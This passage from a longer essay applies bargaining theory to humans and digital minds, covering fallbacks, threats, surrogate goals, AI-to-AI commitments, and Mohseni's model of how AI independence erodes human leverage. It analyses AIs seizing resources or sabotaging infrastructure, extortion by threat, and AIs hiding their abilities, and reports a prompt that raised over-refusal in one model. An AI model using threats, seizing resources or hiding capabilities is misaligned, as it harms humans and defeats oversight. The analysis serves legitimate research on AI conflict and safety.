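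In this case the proviso and the no-interaction baseline give the same result, but the proviso permits some harms. In one of Gauthier's examples, a person upstream dumps waste in a river and kills fish that a neighbour downstream would have caught. The polluter would have dumped the waste even if nobody lived downstream, and so has not taken advantage of the neighbour. A data centre whose waste heat cut the town's output from 4 units to 3 would be a similar case. Starting from 3 instead of 4 would lower the town's final share from 7 to 6.5. Lehning (1990), in *Right Constraints?*, adds that the proviso forbids worsening someone's situation but does not require improving it. A digital side that discovered a cure for cancer and kept it secret would not break the proviso.

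To apply the proviso, a judge needs a history of what each side took and an estimate of how each would have fared without the other. The proviso helps a party that could live well alone but could not defend itself.

Hubin and Lambeth point out that the exception for avoiding a loss has no limit, so a party could do enormous harm to spare itself a small loss. They also give an example of two slave owners, in which the less cruel owner does not count as making the slaves worse off if the crueller one would otherwise have taken them. A company that mistreated a digital mind could make the same excuse by pointing to a competitor that would have treated it worse.

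A further problem is more serious for digital minds. Gauthier bases people's rights over their own bodies and abilities on the assumption that nobody can use another person's abilities without interfering with that person's own use of them. Hubin and Lambeth challenge this by imagining a doctor who puts people into a trance at night and makes them work in his laboratory. They wake rested and never find out. This would be easy with digital minds, since an operator can put a copy to work while the original carries on undisturbed. Gauthier could reply that the original is worse off if it prefers not to be copied. But its protection would then depend on its preferences, which its developer may have chosen.

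### Starting from equal shares

An equal division is the simplest fallback to calculate, since it requires only the total and the number of parties. It favours whichever side would do worse under the other possible fallbacks. In the running example, humans get half of the resources whether or not the talks succeed, compared with a third from an agreement when both fallbacks are zero.

If the fallback is an equal split of a single useful resource, bargaining leaves both parties with that same split. It is already efficient, so neither side can gain unless the other loses. There is no surplus to divide, and every rule that guarantees both parties their fallbacks gives the same result. Choosing this fallback therefore fixes the outcome in advance and needs a defence of equality itself. It is also a poor forecast of what would happen if talks failed, since the two sides would end up with equal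 shares only if some stronger authority imposed them.

If there are several resources, the two sides can still trade after an equal split. For example, if each received half of the farmland and half of the processors, the digital side could trade farmland to humans for processors. Binmore explains that when parties start equal and trade at market-clearing prices, neither ends up preferring the other's bundle to its own. He doubts that this is enough to make the outcome fair, because one party may still benefit much more from its bundle than the other does.

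The table compares the candidates in the running example. The last two columns show the share of resources that humans receive.

| Fallback | Human payoff | Digital payoff | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital side seizes everything usable | 0 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.191 |
| Natural distribution after conflict | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.269 | 0.280 |
| Each side alone, or gains from harm removed | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.481 | 0.483 |
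| Humans before AI | 0.5 | 0 | 0.589 | 0.594 |
| Equal shares | 0.707 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Changing the fallback here moves the human share by as much as 42 percentage points, while switching between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining rules never moves it by more than about 2.5.

If a seizure would end the talks, Binmore's argument moves humans from the first row to the third. The digital side would get about 0.519 by agreeing and 0.5 by seizing, so its threat to leave would not be believable. A theory of rational bargaining can therefore give the same division as a moral rule against profiting from harm. The two would differ if a seizure were worth 0.6 to the digital side, because humans would then get 40%.

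### No interaction or no agreement

The philosopher Paul Viminitz argues for no agreement as the baseline, rather than non-interaction. Gauthier's baseline is what a party would have if the other side were absent, while Viminitz's is what it would have if the other side were present but the two had not come to terms. The baselines are the same if the two sides would ignore each other, but differ if one would profit by attacking.

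This difference can be a matter of life or death for the weaker side. Suppose the digital side wants the land that humans live on and could clear it with almost no loss to itself. Under non-interaction, humans enter the talks with their lives and their quarter of the resources, and bargain only over what cooperation would add. Under no agreement, they enter with nothing and have to bargain for their survival, so any terms better than death count as a gain for them, even terms close to a slave contract.

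Using non-interaction as the disagreement point does not always protect the weaker side. If people had come to rely on digital minds to grow their food and would starve without them, starvation would be their disagreement point on either view. The proviso forbids killing them but does not require anyone to feed them.

A strong party's incentives favour Viminitz's view. The digital minds at the power station would get 5 units by bargaining from Gauthier's baseline and 6 by seizing the station, so they have no self-interested reason to accept his terms. Buchanan similarly concludes that two parties will not agree to let each keep what it produces if one of them does better in anarchy than it could by living off its own work. Binmore finds Gauthier's reasons for his baseline ad hoc and doubts that a theorist can select the starting position at all.

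Gauthier answers that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable, because it rests on ideology, historical accident and differences in technology. If the digital minds won 9 of the 12 units because only they had a certain weapon, the town would have a reason to renegotiate once it found a defence. This reply is weaker if the gap in technology keeps growing.

Another argument for non-interaction is that it discourages arms races. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, illustrates this with a game in which two parties choose whether to invest in predation. If their shares depend on how each would do in a lawless conflict, a party that arms alone gets 4 and the other gets 1, so both arm and each gets 2. Arming brings no advantage if shares depend instead on a baseline without coercion, and each party can then get 3.

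Koons thinks this argument fails because the parties could instead work out how each would do in a conflict from its natural abilities alone, ignoring any weapons or defences it had built. Arming would then be pointless, but the naturally stronger party would still get better terms. This would be hard to apply to digital minds, whose abilities all come from training and hardware that someone paid for. A mind trained to find weaknesses in software can use that skill to repair a hospital's computers or to attack them, and there is no clear way to classify the skill as a natural ability or a weapon.

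Weaker parties can sometimes insist on better terms by joining forces. Koons describes a strong but unproductive person who demands so much that two weaker, more productive people would be better off without him. The two could confine him or refuse to deal with him. Koons concludes that the possibility of such an alliance limits how much a strong party can claim, but that it does not show Gauthier's baseline is correct. Humans facing a stronger digital side could do this only with powerful allies, which might have to include other digital minds.

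Viminitz's baseline is suitable for predicting what a party would accept, as long as the prediction accounts for the difference between impasse and exit. As an account of justice, it is open to John Rawls's objection that an advantage in making threats gives a party no moral claim.

### When the fallback is deletion

If talks between a company and its workers fail, the workers can go home. A digital mind that runs on the other party's hardware cannot leave, and the owner decides whether to keep it running, pause it, store it or delete it.

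Anthropic has already limited its own choice by committing to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. No model bargained for this commitment. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, that model was retired on 5 January 2026 and was the first to go through the company's full retirement process, which includes an interview about the model's own view of being retired. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company hopes to make past models publicly available again. For these models, the fallback is storage with an unknown chance of being restarted.

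Whether the digital side would be deleted or stored if talks failed can change the terms of an agreement. Suppose humans would keep their quarter of the resources, and the digital side would be deleted, with a payoff of 0. The Nash solution then gives humans 59%. If the owner would instead store the digital side, with a 40% chance of later restarting it on terms worth 0.5, storage is worth 0.2 to the digital side, and the human share falls to 50%. An owner who wants better terms therefore has a reason to keep any promise of storage vague.

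Deletion also produces the same payoffs as the row for humans before AI, so using the world before AI as the fallback has the same effect on the bargain as assuming that humans would delete the digital side if talks failed.

### Whether non-existence can be a payoff

A mind can have a payoff even for an outcome in which it no longer exists, because payoffs in standard bargaining theory only represent preferences. As Binmore stresses, an outcome has a higher number because the party prefers it, not the other way round. People have preferences about what happens after their deaths, which is why they buy life insurance. A digital mind that wanted to build as many factories as possible could judge its own deletion by how many factories others would go on to build.

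We can place deletion on the digital mind's scale by looking at its choices between gambles. Suppose it is indifferent between getting half of the resources for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of everything and a 50% chance of deletion. If everything counts as 1 and half counts as 0.5, deletion counts as 0. Another digital mind might be as satisfied with deletion as with half of the resources, because humans would continue its project. Deletion would then count as 0.5, and the human share would fall from 59% to 37%.

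Developers could influence the bargain by shaping how digital minds feel about deletion. A mind that dreaded deletion would accept poor terms to avoid it, while one that barely cared would be hard to pressure with the threat. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is objectionable to engineer the preferences of new minds so that they will consent to an arrangement, and they suggest imagining the same thing done to human children. They also leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. Deleting one copy out of a thousand may do little harm to a person who survives in the others, but if each copy is a separate person, deletion is death for that copy.

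Non-existence is harder to score if payoffs measure well-being. Shulman and Bostrom mention that deletion could be bad for a digital mind either because it would deprive the mind of a long life it might have had or because death could be bad in itself. But a mind could be worse off if its owner responded to failed talks by keeping it running in misery instead of deleting it.

A mind that nobody ever makes cannot suffer either kind of harm and has no preferences. If an outsider thinks the world would have been better with the mind in it, that is part of the outsider's payoff. Failed talks also cannot result in a mind never having been made, since a mind has to exist to take part in them. Never having been made can serve only as a comparison for judging how someone has treated an existing mind.

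Gauthier's test compares how one party fares with how it would have fared in the other's absence. Hubin and Lambeth ask how long that absence should last. If it means that the other party never existed, parents could treat a child terribly without making the child worse off, since the child would not exist without them. A company could likewise keep almost everything a digital mind produced and argue that the mind was still better off than if the company had never made it. If the absence is only brief, the test becomes too strict, because someone who lost a fair competition would have done better if the winner had been away that day.

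Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that people who create a mind owe it more because they created it. They compare the relationship to that between parent and child, and hold that people would probably have obligations to such an AI that they do not ordinarily have to human strangers. If they are right, a company cannot justify offering a digital mind worse terms by counting its existence as a benefit the company has already given it.

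## Fallbacks built on threats

In bargaining theory, a threat is a fallback action that a party declares in order to get better terms, because the action would hurt the other party. A company that owns a digital mind's hardware can choose the fallback that puts the most pressure on the mind during talks. The mind may have a similar choice, such as between sabotaging a town's power station and going back to its own solar panels.

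### Nash's model of threats

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) let the parties choose their own fallbacks. Each first commits to what it will do if there is no agreement. They then bargain as in Nash's earlier theory, with the payoffs from the two committed actions as the disagreement point. Each party can foresee how the agreement will depend on that point, so it commits to the action that will get it the best agreement, even if another action would serve it better after a breakdown.

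When the parties can transfer payoffs one for one, as with electricity, they split the surplus equally. Each party then gets

half of the joint total + half of (its own fallback − the other party's fallback)

Lowering the other side's fallback by one unit therefore helps a party as much as raising its own by one unit. Suppose the digital minds could sabotage the town's equipment, in which case the town would lose 3 units a day and the digital minds would lose 1. The town could shade some of the solar panels, in which case the digital minds would lose 1 unit and the town would lose 0.5. As before, an agreement would produce 12 units.

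| Commitments | Fallback (town, digital minds) | Agreement (town, digital minds) |
|---|---|---|
| No threats | 4, 2 | 7, 5 |
| Digital minds will sabotage | 1, 1 | 6, 6 |
| Town will shade the panels | 3.5, 1 | 7.25, 4.75 |
| Both | 0.5, 0 | 6.25, 5.75 |

Each side gets more by committing to the harmful action, whatever the other side does, so both commit. The digital minds gain 0.75 units compared with a bargain without threats. Neither side carries out its threat, because they reach an agreement. If they failed to agree, both would regret their commitments.

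Threats can even leave a party with less than it would have had with no threats or agreements. In an example from *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), two parties get 3 each if both act in their own interests. With that as the fallback, the Nash solution gives them 4 each. But one party could instead take an action that lowers its own payoff to 2 and the other's to −3. If it commits to doing so unless they reach an agreement, the Nash solution gives it 4.75 and the other party 2.5.

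### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, give a formula for what Nash's model predicts when the parties can pay each other. They call the result the coco value, short for cooperative-competitive. For party A it is

½ × (largest joint total) + value of the game in which A receives ½ × (A's payoff − B's payoff) and B loses the same amount

The game in the second term is zero-sum, so whatever one party gains, the other loses. Its value is the highest average result A can guarantee itself while B tries to keep that result low. B's coco value is the first term minus the second.

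In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first seller makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1, and they split the customers if they choose the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and make $300 and $100. They make the most together, $680, if the first goes to the beach and the second to the airport. In the zero-sum game, both again choose the beach, where half the difference between their profits is $100. The first seller's coco value is half of the $680 plus this $100, or $440, and the second's is half of the $680 minus $100, or $240. To reach these amounts, the first seller pays the second $160 of the $600 made at the beach.

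*Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (Kalai and Kalai, 2010) describes the second term as a transfer from the party in the weaker strategic position to the one in the stronger position. The hot-dog sellers' positions depend only on how well they sell hot dogs. At the power station, the term also counts the ability to sabotage equipment, and the formula gives the town 6 + 0.25 = 6.25 units, as in the last row of the table. Kohlberg and Neyman, in *Cooperative strategic games*, define a value for any number of parties that also accounts for their ability to threaten each other.

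### The price of an act that never happens

Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on bargaining theory, shows in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* how the coco value rewards players for finding ways to hurt each other. Suppose A learns to do something that costs A nothing and that B would pay $1,000 to avoid. If A commits to doing it, the difference between A's fallback and B's grows by $1,000, so the second term of the formula grows by $500. The first term stays the same because the best joint plan does not include the act. B therefore pays A $500 to prevent something that A had no other reason to do.

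The threat still works if the act is expensive. If the act costs A an amount c and harms B by h, the threat extracts (h − c) / 2, so when h is $1,000, an act that costs A $900 extracts $50. A would also spend up to $500 to invent a costless version, and B would spend up to $500 on a reliable defence. As Diffractor points out, everyone has a reason to invent nastier ways to hurt the others, even if nobody intends to use them.

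An owner could make such a threat against a digital mind while giving up very little. In the running example, humans get 59% of the resources if, after a breakdown, they would keep their quarter and delete the digital side, which counts as 0 for the digital side. Suppose the owner could instead commit to keeping the digital side running in misery, which the digital side would rate at −0.5. If humans would still keep their full quarter after carrying this out, the Nash solution would give them about 80%.

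### The axiom that more options never hurt

Kalai and Kalai proved that the coco value is the only solution that satisfies five axioms. One of them, monotonicity in strategies, requires that giving a party another option never lowers the value that party receives. Nash's 1953 theory includes a similar axiom. Diffractor argues that monotonicity is the axiom to give up.

Kalai and Kalai defend the axiom by arguing that an arbitrator should not punish a party for revealing what it can do. For example, if digital minds lost out by admitting that they could repair the town's turbines, they might hide the skill, and both sides would be worse off.

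Diffractor's counterexample is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one driver's car was built without a steering wheel, any sensible opponent will swerve. If someone then installs a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that this driver swerve some of the time, so the driver does worse with the extra option.

The proof that the axioms lead to the coco value uses a similar comparison. If A's harshest action were its only one, B would do best to accept the coco value. By the axiom, restoring A's other options cannot lower what A gets, so A must still receive at least its coco value. The same argument applies to B, and since the two coco values add up to the joint total, each party gets exactly its own.

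Diffractor rejects the step in which A gets its other options back. A town might pay to repair a dam that would otherwise collapse and flood it, but that does not mean the town should pay a dam owner who threatens to open the gates, because the owner could leave them shut.

### Fallbacks that neither side would want to change

Diffractor proposes using a fallback that neither side would want to deviate from if talks actually failed. The parties would still maximize their joint total and split the surplus equally. At the power station, neither sabotage nor shading the panels would benefit the side that did it, so the fallback returns to 4 and 2 and the agreement to 7 and 5.

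Diffractor's fallback is a correlated equilibrium. The parties receive recommendations from a shared source of randomness, and neither can gain by ignoring its recommendation as long as the other follows its own. A traffic light works this way for two drivers at a crossroads. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the parties choose independently. Correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria. Parties able to carry out a joint agreement could presumably also follow a joint signal if negotiations break down.

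Diffractor admits two large gaps. There are usually many correlated equilibria, and nobody has a principled way to choose one. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) includes a version of Chicken in which, if one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 5 and the second gets 1. Both get 3 if they both swerve and −9 if they crash. The two outcomes in which only one driver swerves are both equilibria, and both reach the highest possible total of 6. The final division could therefore be 5 and 1 or 1 and 5, depending on which equilibrium serves as the fallback. The same problem affects the $1,000 act if it costs A nothing. A would gain nothing by refraining, so a fallback in which A does it still qualifies. If the act cost A even a cent, that fallback would not qualify.

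The other gap is in bargains with more than two parties. To divide a surplus among them, Diffractor would use the Shapley value, which gives each party a share based on how much it adds to the groups it could join. This requires knowing what each group could get alone, which depends on whether the outsiders unite against it, act separately or fight among themselves. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* raises a related problem for fallbacks based on Nash equilibria. In some bargains, every division that no group would want to abandon leaves at least one party worse off than it would be in the equilibrium.

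### Whether to commit to the harsh action

Binmore dismissed threats to leave if the party making them would do better by staying. Nash's model avoids this objection by assuming that parties must carry out their threats. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* points out that humans often cannot bind themselves this way, so the model may fit them poorly. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) finds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts.

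A commenter on Diffractor's post thought that committing to the harsh action might be rational. Under some decision theories, an agent should choose the policy with the best overall results instead of judging each action when the time comes. If a policy of going straight after failed talks gets a driver a better agreement, the driver should adopt it under these theories, and the other driver has no reason to treat it as a bluff. The commenter added that an equilibrium fallback would encourage parties to change their preferences before bargaining, so that the harsh action became what they wanted to do. Developers could do this to a digital mind by retraining it.

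The target can also choose a policy, and its best policy may be to refuse all such demands. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* suggests that rational agents should not give in to coercion, and so should not treat a threat as the disagreement point. If both sides reason this way, the threatener commits to punishing refusal, the target commits to refusing, and the punishment goes ahead.

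Other people's reactions affect both the extortionist's policy and the target's. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes an extortionist with twenty targets who may want one to resist, because punishing that one deters the other nineteen from resisting. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that a target who gives in to a demand for $10,000 may lose much more than that if giving in encourages other extortionists to try the same thing.

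### Commitments between AI systems

AI systems might be able to bind themselves more firmly than people can, for example by leaving a negotiation to a program that the other side can inspect. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) divides a negotiation between two such AIs into two phases. In the first, each AI can commit to limits on the program it will use, open or close channels for learning about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. This phase ends when each AI knows which program the other has committed to. In the second, they state their demands and what they will do if those demands are incompatible.

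A program can make its demands depend on the other program. In DiGiovanni's example, an AI demands everything if it can prove that its opponent would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree. An AI that cannot yet make the commitment it wants might also close its communication channels so that its opponent gains nothing by rushing to commit first, but the opponent might do the same.

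Nash's parties always reach an agreement, so they never have to carry out their threats. DiGiovanni does not assume that the AIs predict each other correctly or reach an equilibrium. One might lock in a demand for 50% of a resource and the other a demand for 70%, and both would then have to follow their fallback policies. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization that studies conflict between AI systems, describes how a short delay could cause such a clash. Two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60%, and neither learns of the other's commitment in time. Each could have promised to back down if their demands were incompatible, but it might have feared that the other would exploit the promise by demanding more.

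Threats that go wrong could cancel much of what bargaining achieves. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill expect enormous gains from trade between groups with different values, for much the same reason that Shulman and Bostrom's compromise suits both humans and digital minds. But a group could extort resources by threatening to create what another group most hates, such as large numbers of mistreated animals.

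Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value, if bad things matter more than good ones or take fewer resources to produce. For example, if 1% of resources went to carrying out threats, and each unit did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary unit does good, the harm would slightly outweigh all the good done with the other 99%. People with better values might also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if no threats were carried out. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that they have not studied threats in depth and that little public research exists, partly because writing about threats could encourage people to make them. They do not estimate how likely such a loss is.

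### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that people give an AI agent so that anyone threatening it can target something harmless. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves a market. Bob tells the AI agent that makes decisions for him to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same and is just as likely to work, but if the agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob's business is unharmed.

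Surrogate goals do not prevent extortion, so in the $1,000 case the target might still pay $500. But if talks broke down one time in ten, the target's expected loss from carried-out threats would fall from $100 to zero. Unlike a policy of never giving in, a surrogate goal gives the threatener no reason to object. The target also does not have to work out how strong the threatener's position is, as it would if it offered to pay to be left alone.

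Alice has to believe that the agent really cares about the burned money. Even then, she has no particular reason to prefer the harmless threat, since the two threats work equally well. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but this could backfire if Alice does not know about the surrogate goal.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could behave this way by writing 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and correcting them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in the company's directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn as much money as spreading the rumours would have cost. Each scenario also had a pointless version, in which the threatened action mattered to nobody. The researchers usually sampled 20 responses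 to each threat and compared how often the model gave in.

They compared four methods:

- A single prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as it answered ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure asked a model to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into an ordinary threat, and respond to the translation in a fresh conversation that did not mention surrogate goals.
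- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned for the translation step.

Fine-tuning matched the responses to ordinary threats most closely, followed closely by the three-step procedure, while the single prompt did much worse. The researchers also tested 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, because a surrogate goal should not make an agent try to prevent money from burning in those cases. The three-step procedure changed the models' behaviour there by at most 1–5%, depending on the model, compared with a little over 5% for the single prompt when models could reason before answering and about 9% for fine-tuned models. The single prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some standard tests of ability, apparently because it refused more questions.

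These results show that developers can teach the behaviour without much damage to the rest of a model, at least when the model only has to choose whether to give in. The models are now old, and GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the three-step procedure produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats and others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones, so the researchers had to write prompts to correct this. Bob also needs Alice to switch to the harmless threat, and the researchers did not test whether a threatener would do so.

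### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that makes them all better off whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The parties do not have to agree on a fair division, or even on what would happen without the change.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct such improvements using what they call token games. In one version of Chicken, the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never concede on their own, because swerving always gives them a higher payoff. Before playing, the drivers agree that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they commit to what they will do for each combination.

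| What the drivers write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second actually concedes, and the first keeps 5 of the 8 points and hands over the other 3. If both write "dare", they draw lots, with only a 5 in 12 chance of actually crashing. Each payoff in the token game is 2.5 plus half the original payoff, so the drivers have the same incentives as before and should write down whatever they would have done in the original game. A driver who expects to win at Chicken and one who expects a crash can both accept the change.

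The drivers can gain by involving an outsider, even if conceding is impossible and their best total is 6. They agree that if both write "dare", they will avoid the crash and pay out the 24 points this saves, which leaves them with −9 each, as in the original game. Before playing, they sell the right to receive those points. A buyer who expects each driver to write "dare" one time in six would pay up to two thirds of a point, which the drivers share. The drivers must not learn the price until they have played, so that it does not affect their choices.

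Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 randomly generated two-player games of each size, from three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments produced improvements much more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. But payments tended to make it harder to choose among the possible improvements, because they let the parties divide the gains in more ways. That choice is another bargaining problem, with the original game as its fallback.

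The Center on Long-Term Risk also considers bargains in which the parties keep their demands but agree to a less destructive conflict. In its example, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor, and one demands 50% of the influence while the other demands 80%. If they fail to agree, both will try to seize power, and one will also set off a doomsday device. Each could commit to a conflict without the device if the other makes a matching commitment.

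Making conflict less harmful could encourage both sides to demand more. The center therefore expects parties to accept such a change only if it does not give the other side a reason to demand more. They may need to adopt surrogate goals before making any other bargaining commitments, so that whoever sets the demands still has something to lose from the threats. Developers could also accidentally prevent an AI from adopting surrogate goals. If they forbade it to change its goals without human approval, and a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve, it could never adopt one.

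## Control of compute and dependence on human work

A party can have leverage without threatening harm if it supplies something the other side needs. Digital minds still depend on people to make chips, run power stations and repair data centres, and some writers hope this dependence will keep humans well off however capable AI becomes. Mohseni quotes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who argued in 2022 that people keep their bargaining power if they "remain indispensable for value creation". Mohseni models how long such leverage could protect humans from an AI that does not care about them.

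### Payoffs, independence and care

Humans and an AI population divide one unit of resources. The human payoff is again 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the human share and s is the productivity of resources in human hands. The AI population has its own goal, such as building factories. It produces κ(1 − x) towards that goal if humans get enough to keep working, and κθ(1 − x) if they do not.

| Quantity | Meaning |
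|---|---|
| Capability, κ | The AI's output per unit of resources at full productivity |
| Upkeep share, x̄ | The smallest share that sustains human workers, institutions and infrastructure |
| Independence, θ | The fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps without human help |
| Human cost of conflict, δ | The fraction of their pre-AI payoff that humans lose if talks fail |
| AI cost of conflict, γ | The AI's loss if talks fail, as a fraction of its largest possible output |
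| Bargaining power, p | The AI's bargaining weight, which leaves 1 − p for humans |
| Care, α | The weight the AI puts on the human payoff, which leaves 1 − α for its own output |

Mohseni's argument depends on the gap between the human no-interaction baseline and the human disagreement point. The baseline is the payoff from all the resources at s = 1, about 0.63, and the disagreement point is 1 − δ times the baseline. If a breakdown would halve the human payoff, through fighting or through the loss of land and energy to the AI, the disagreement point is about 0.32. An agreement worth 0.4 to humans would then be better for them than a breakdown but worse than never interacting with the AI.

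Mohseni calls a relationship mutualistic only if it leaves both sides above their baselines. The AI's baseline is what it could produce with all the resources and no human help.

### When an uncaring AI will pay enough

If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, humans need only a tenth as much to match their old position, because 1 − e^(−10 × 0.1) equals 1 − e^(−1). Suppose 5% is enough to keep humans working, and the AI has a capability of 100 and does not care about them.

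With an independence of 0.7, the AI can produce 70 units by taking everything and working alone, or 90 by leaving humans a tenth and keeping their help. It gains 20 units by paying them. With an independence of 0.95, it could produce 95 units alone, so paying humans a tenth would cost it 5. The two options are equally good at 0.9. More generally, a division that leaves both sides above their baselines exists only if

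θ < 1 − (the larger of x̄ and the share humans need to match their old position)

This condition does not depend on how capable the AI is. An AI ten times as capable would choose between 700 units and 900, so it would have the same reason to pay. Greater capability ends the exchange only if it also makes the AI more independent. Mohseni assumes that greater capability will have this effect, for example because robots could take over the supply chain for computing, but grants that new tasks for humans might keep appearing.

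When an AI is fully independent of humans, they add nothing to its output, and an AI that doesn't care about them loses by leaving them any resources. Humans then have bargaining power only if they can reduce its output. The AI will give up at most the fraction of its output that it would lose if negotiations broke down, so humans who need a tenth of the resources must be able to destroy more than a tenth of its largest possible output. Being able to destroy 15 units would be enough against an AI with a capability of 100, but would secure at most 1.5% of the resources against an AI with a capability of 1,000.

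The two kinds of leverage are additive. An AI with an independence of 0.95 that would also lose 8% of its largest possible output in a breakdown would leave humans up to 13%. But Mohseni does not count a relationship that rests only on humans' ability to cause damage as mutualism, because the AI would do better if there were no humans.

### Why humans can be needed and still lose

The exchange condition establishes only that a good enough division exists. The parties may agree on a different one. Take the same example with an independence of 0.5, well below the limit of 0.9, and a breakdown that would cost humans half of their old payoff. The weighted Nash solution gives these results:

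| AI's bargaining weight | Human share | Human payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 0.53 |
| Close to 1 | 5% | 0.39 |

Humans' payoff falls below their baseline of 0.63 once the AI's bargaining weight passes about 0.82. As the weight approaches 1, their payoff approaches the larger of what they would get in a breakdown and what the upkeep share is worth to them. Here the upkeep share is worth more, so the AI gives humans just enough to keep them working, even though it would lose half of its productivity without them. If a breakdown left humans no worse off than their baseline, they would refuse any terms below it, so their payoff could not fall that far.

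Mohseni also traces an illustrative path on which an AI gradually gains capability, independence and bargaining power. The exchange condition holds on this path until independence reaches 0.67, but humans fall below their baseline when independence is only about 0.34. Across 16,384 combinations of parameter values, the condition held in 62%, but exchange alone left both sides above their baselines in only 37%. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities. Humans who foresaw falling below their baseline might halt the AI's development, since an AI that is growing stronger cannot easily commit to keeping today's terms.

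Competition among AIs would improve the terms for humans. If several AIs bid to work with the same humans, they would raise the human share to 1 − θ, the point at which the winner gains nothing from winning. That share is half of the resources when independence (θ) is 0.5, but only 5% when it is 0.95. AIs that are copies of one model, or that one developer runs, might not bid against each other.

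### How much care humans would need

Once an AI is fully independent and humans cannot lower its payoff, only its care for them can keep them above their baseline. In the example, leaving humans a tenth of the resources reduces the output of an AI with a capability of 100 by ten units and gives humans a payoff of 0.63. For the AI to benefit too, it must value a point of human payoff about 16 times as much as a unit of its own output, which requires α to be at least 0.94.

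This minimum applies under any bargaining rule and equals κx_h / (κx_h + 0.63), where x_h is the share humans need to match their old position. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power needs to care somewhat more than this, because it stops giving resources to humans once it values keeping the next bit more than the good it would do them.

| AI's capability | Minimum care under any rule | Care needed if the AI has nearly all the bargaining power |
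|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

The individual figures depend on the units in which Mohseni measures the two payoffs, but the rise towards 1 does not. The rise does require the AI's goals to be insatiable, meaning that the value of another unit of resources to the AI must grow without limit relative to its value to humans at the share that restores their old position. An AI that wanted as many factories as possible might have such goals, but one that wanted a thousand would have little use for more resources after building them.

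The required level of care also stops rising if resources become more productive in human hands as fast as the AI becomes more capable. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power needs a care level of 0.73 whether capability and human productivity are both 10 or both 1,000. Among the cases in Mohseni's check with high independence, high AI bargaining power and large human losses from conflict, the median required level was 0.98 if the value of the AI's goals grew with capability and 0.51 if it did not. The choice of bargaining rule made much less difference. With independence above 0.8, the median was 0.97 under the Nash solution and 0.96 under both Kalai–Smorodinsky and the egalitarian rule.

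An AI that cares about something that only partly tracks human welfare will bargain as if it cared less about humans. For example, suppose an AI with α = 0.95 cares about a satisfaction score, half of which stays the same however humans fare. It will bargain like an AI with α of about 0.90 that cares about humans directly. Developers would also have to maintain the required level of care, even though less caring variants might spread faster and capable AIs might hide their abilities.

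### Leverage belongs to whoever controls the chokepoint

Mohseni's results so far treat humans as one party, but an AI may need some people much more than others. Suppose two towns can each maintain the data centres an AI runs on, and each would get a payoff of 0.32 without a deal. If one asks for 0.6, the other can win the contract by asking for 0.5, and the first can then ask for 0.4. They keep undercutting each other until the winner gets 0.32, even if the AI could not operate without help from one of them. The towns could keep the value of their work only by bargaining together.

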